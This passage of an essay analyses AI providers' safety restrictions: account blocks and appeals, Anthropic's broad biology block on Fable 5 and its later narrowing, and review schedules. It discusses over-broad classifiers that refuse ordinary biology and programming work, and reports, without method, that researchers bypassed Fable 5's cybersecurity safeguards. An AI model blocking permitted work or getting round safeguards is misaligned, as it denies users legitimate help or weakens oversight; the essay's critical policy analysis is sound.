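1 − 0.999⁷ ≈ 0.007

If it covers everyone, the whole organisation loses about half of its days:

1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50

OpenAI's real thresholds are presumably higher than one flag, but the comparison holds for any rule that lets one person's flags restrict everybody.

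A company can still have good reasons to restrict the organisation. If the app doesn't identify its users, the company can't tell an attacker from other users, and an attacker who loses one account may open another. The threat of losing access also gives developers a reason to send identifiers.

Under OpenAI's general guide, organisations get more warning than individuals about dangerous biology requests. If an organisation repeatedly exceeds the risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. It cuts off access only if the requests continue past a set time, usually seven days. This gives the organisation roughly seven days to find the cause before the restriction starts, whereas in the cybersecurity guide seven days is how long the restriction lasts. A block on an individual user has no grace period, so identifying users protects the organisation but exposes a wrongly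 blocked user to a harsher penalty.

### Appeals

Appeals matter most for long restrictions. If a restriction lasts a week and an appeal takes ten days, the restriction expires automatically before the appeal can help. Anthropic says on its warnings and appeals page that replies are taking longer than normal. An appeal is the only remedy for a permanent block, so OpenAI's inability to unblock an identifier is a serious gap.

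The best public figures come from Anthropic's Transparency Hub. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 10.6% of the number appealed. In the second half of 2025, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3.3%.

Neither percentage is the share of bans that were wrong. If every overturned ban was a mistake, there were at least 42,000 mistakes in the first half of 2026, or 0.37% of all bans. If bans that weren't appealed were as likely to be wrong as those that were, there would be about 1.2 million mistakes. The true number is probably well below that, because innocent people have more reason to appeal and a spammer can open another account. The figures cover all bans, including those for using Claude from an unsupported country, so they can't show how accurate the biology or cybersecurity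 safeguards are.

An appeal also requires the user to know what happened. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a developer reports losing a ChatGPT Pro account in June 2026 after testing the security of their own app. OpenAI rejected the appeal, and the developer could only guess at the cause. Nobody has confirmed this report, and OpenAI may have had evidence that the post leaves out. Another thread, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, asks for warnings that developers can learn from "instead of guessing what went wrong".

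The usual objection to such notices is that attackers would learn from them too. Anthropic used a version of this argument for a safeguard in Fable 5 that, without telling users, made the model less effective at helping to develop advanced language models. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe visible safeguards, so these take longer to make robust, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. After protests, Anthropic apologised in June 2026 and made the safeguard visible. The explanation may well be true, but users can't appeal against a restriction they don't know about, and a company gets fewer reports of mistakes if its users can't notice them. A notice can give the general subject, the end date and how to appeal without revealing which words triggered the classifier.

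Appeals need a reviewer other than the original classifier, which would probably repeat its mistake. The decision also has to reach every system that enforces the restriction. In April 2026, users complained that Claude didn't recognise their approved cybersecurity exemptions when they used the API, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. In August, OpenAI's help page for its cybersecurity programme reported that a technical mistake had led the company to remove some individuals' verified access. They had to apply again with no guarantee of approval, and the programme allowed no appeals against a failed verification.

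### Fable 5's biology block

Unlike account restrictions, which start with something a user did, Fable 5's biology block applied to everyone from the first day. When Anthropic launched the model on June 9, 2026, most requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker Opus 4.8. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons.

Anthropic gave two reasons why the narrow block might no longer be enough. It was worried about well-resourced attackers seeking help with high-risk research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Although nobody had trained them for the task, Anthropic's strongest models did better than specialised protein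 models.

A third reason, speed, explains why the block also covered ordinary biology. Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", and promised to narrow them later.

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The controls barred access for foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30 after a Commerce Department review, as Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) also reports.

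These controls had nothing to do with biology, but they led to a restriction that outlasted them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and concluded that the bypass had exposed no unique ability. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the bypass technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless programming more often than before. The order ended after 18 days, but the extra false positives continued after Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic promised to reduce them but gave no date.

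The biology block took longer to change. According to its August 7 announcement, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate blocked from allowed content, to describe harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and tested it. The broad block had lasted about two months, though Fable 5 was available for only about 40 days of that time.

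In Anthropic's tests, the change cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain lab results and symptoms, teach biology, and help healthcare professionals with more clinical tasks. Anthropic still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research. A report by the consultancy IntuitionLabs describes similar rerouting in Fable 5.1, released in September.

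The 85% figure can't show whether the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Suppose that the old classifier stopped 1,000 requests, of which 990 were harmless and 10 were harmful, and that the new one stops 150 of the same requests. Two very different results would fit:

| Result | Harmless requests stopped | Harmful requests stopped | Fewer fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
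| Better classifier | 140 | 10 | 85% |
| Looser classifier | 150 | 0 | 85% |

Anthropic says only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. Most importantly, it didn't publish how many harmful requests the old and new versions missed. The announcement also doesn't give the number of fallbacks before and after the change, or the share of the remaining fallbacks that are mistakes. Publishing a miss rate for each version would reveal much less than publishing the harmful test prompts, which there may be good reasons to keep secret.

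### Early release with a broad block, or later release with a narrow one

Anthropic could have held Fable 5 back until the classifier was more precise, which it says would have taken weeks or months. The early release was clearly better for most users, who got a stronger model sooner. Biologists gained less, but they didn't lose much compared with a delay, during which they would have been using Opus 4.8 anyway. They would have been worse off without the fallback, if the system had simply refused biology questions and Opus 4.8 had no longer been available.

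The argument also assumes that the block works. Releasing a model exposes it to attackers, and the first bypass reported to the government came within days. If a bypass of the biology safeguards helped someone start an epidemic, no later update could undo the harm, whereas a company can recover from a two-month delay. Anthropic addresses this with a safety margin, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary should reach only material that is probably harmless. A broad block makes an early release safer, but the risk rises when the company narrows it, so narrowing it in August needed at least as much evidence as the launch did.

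Delaying a release doesn't guarantee narrow safeguards either. OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against cyberattacks and unauthorised actions by the model. It still expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, including for defensive security work. Some of a safeguard's mistakes may only show up in real use. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, partly to find and reduce false positives, and a model that nobody outside the company uses provides no such data.

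For Fable 5's biology block, early release looks like the better choice if the fallback was adequate and the block held. There is no public report that it failed in those two months, though successful misuse might not become public. The main danger for users is that a temporary block becomes permanent because most customers never notice it. Anthropic narrowed its block fairly quickly, but it had only promised to do so "as soon as possible". Biologists could have held the company to a published review date. None of this applies to a model with downloadable weights, because the developer can't recall it.

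### Expiry dates and reviews

A big practical advantage of a fixed expiry date is that nobody has to act to end the restriction. The user knows when it will end, and a busy safety team can't extend it by forgetting about it. European law uses a similar approach for online platforms. Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post "manifestly illegal content", but only after a warning and for a reasonable period. Because the rule covers only plainly illegal content, it doesn't settle how to treat someone who has only asked suspicious questions. If anything, weaker evidence should lead to a milder and shorter restriction.

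An attacker can wait for a restriction to expire, and a seven-day limit is unlikely to deter someone who is planning a biological attack over several months. Expiry therefore makes sense only if the classifiers keep checking new requests after the account returns to normal, and if confirmed misuse has a longer penalty than an ambiguous flag.

An expiry date is harder to justify for a safeguard that covers a whole subject. A dangerous pathogen stays just as dangerous from one month to the next, and Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. If the biology block had expired automatically after 60 days, Fable 5 would have lost it even if no better classifier was ready.

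OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan calls the lead of today's top laboratories "temporary" and expects advanced cyber abilities to become available worldwide. Once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, blocking it in one model protects fewer people while still hindering defenders. The right time to lift the block depends on what other models can do, so nobody can set a date in advance. Biological abilities will probably spread too, but defenders can't distribute a vaccine as quickly as a software patch, so a company should be slower to conclude that its block on biological help no longer matters.

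Anthropic has already used this kind of evidence. It judged the Amazon bypass to be minor because weaker models could do the same work, and "capability gain" is one of the four criteria it proposes for rating such bypasses. Reviewers could apply the same test to a safeguard by asking how much an attacker would gain if the company removed it. But each company could point to its competitors to justify loosening its own rules, until all of them allow help that none would have allowed alone. For the worst biological risks, the fact that one unsafe model is already available is a poor reason to release another.

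A review can also fail because it never happens, or because the company that wrote the rule always finds a reason to keep it. The best solution is to set the date of the review in advance, leave its result open, and decide beforehand what happens if nobody does the review.

| Restriction | What should end it | If nobody reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra checks after ambiguous flags | A fixed date, with a limit on extensions | It ends |
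| Block after confirmed misuse | New evidence, or an appeal to a person | It stays, but the user can still appeal |
| Emergency classifier after a bypass | A review within weeks of both misses and false positives | It stays, and the company explains the delay publicly |
| Block on a dangerous subject | A scheduled review that finds a narrower block safe enough | It stays, and the company explains the delay publicly |

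For the last two, reviewers should run the old and new classifiers on the same harmless and harmful requests, including disguised ones, and publish both error rates. The harmful set has to be large, because a small one can't rule out a low miss rate and an attacker can try more than once. Reviewers should also decide beforehand how many extra misses they would accept for a given reduction in false positives, because blocked users complain every day, while a missed attack may not be discovered until much later.
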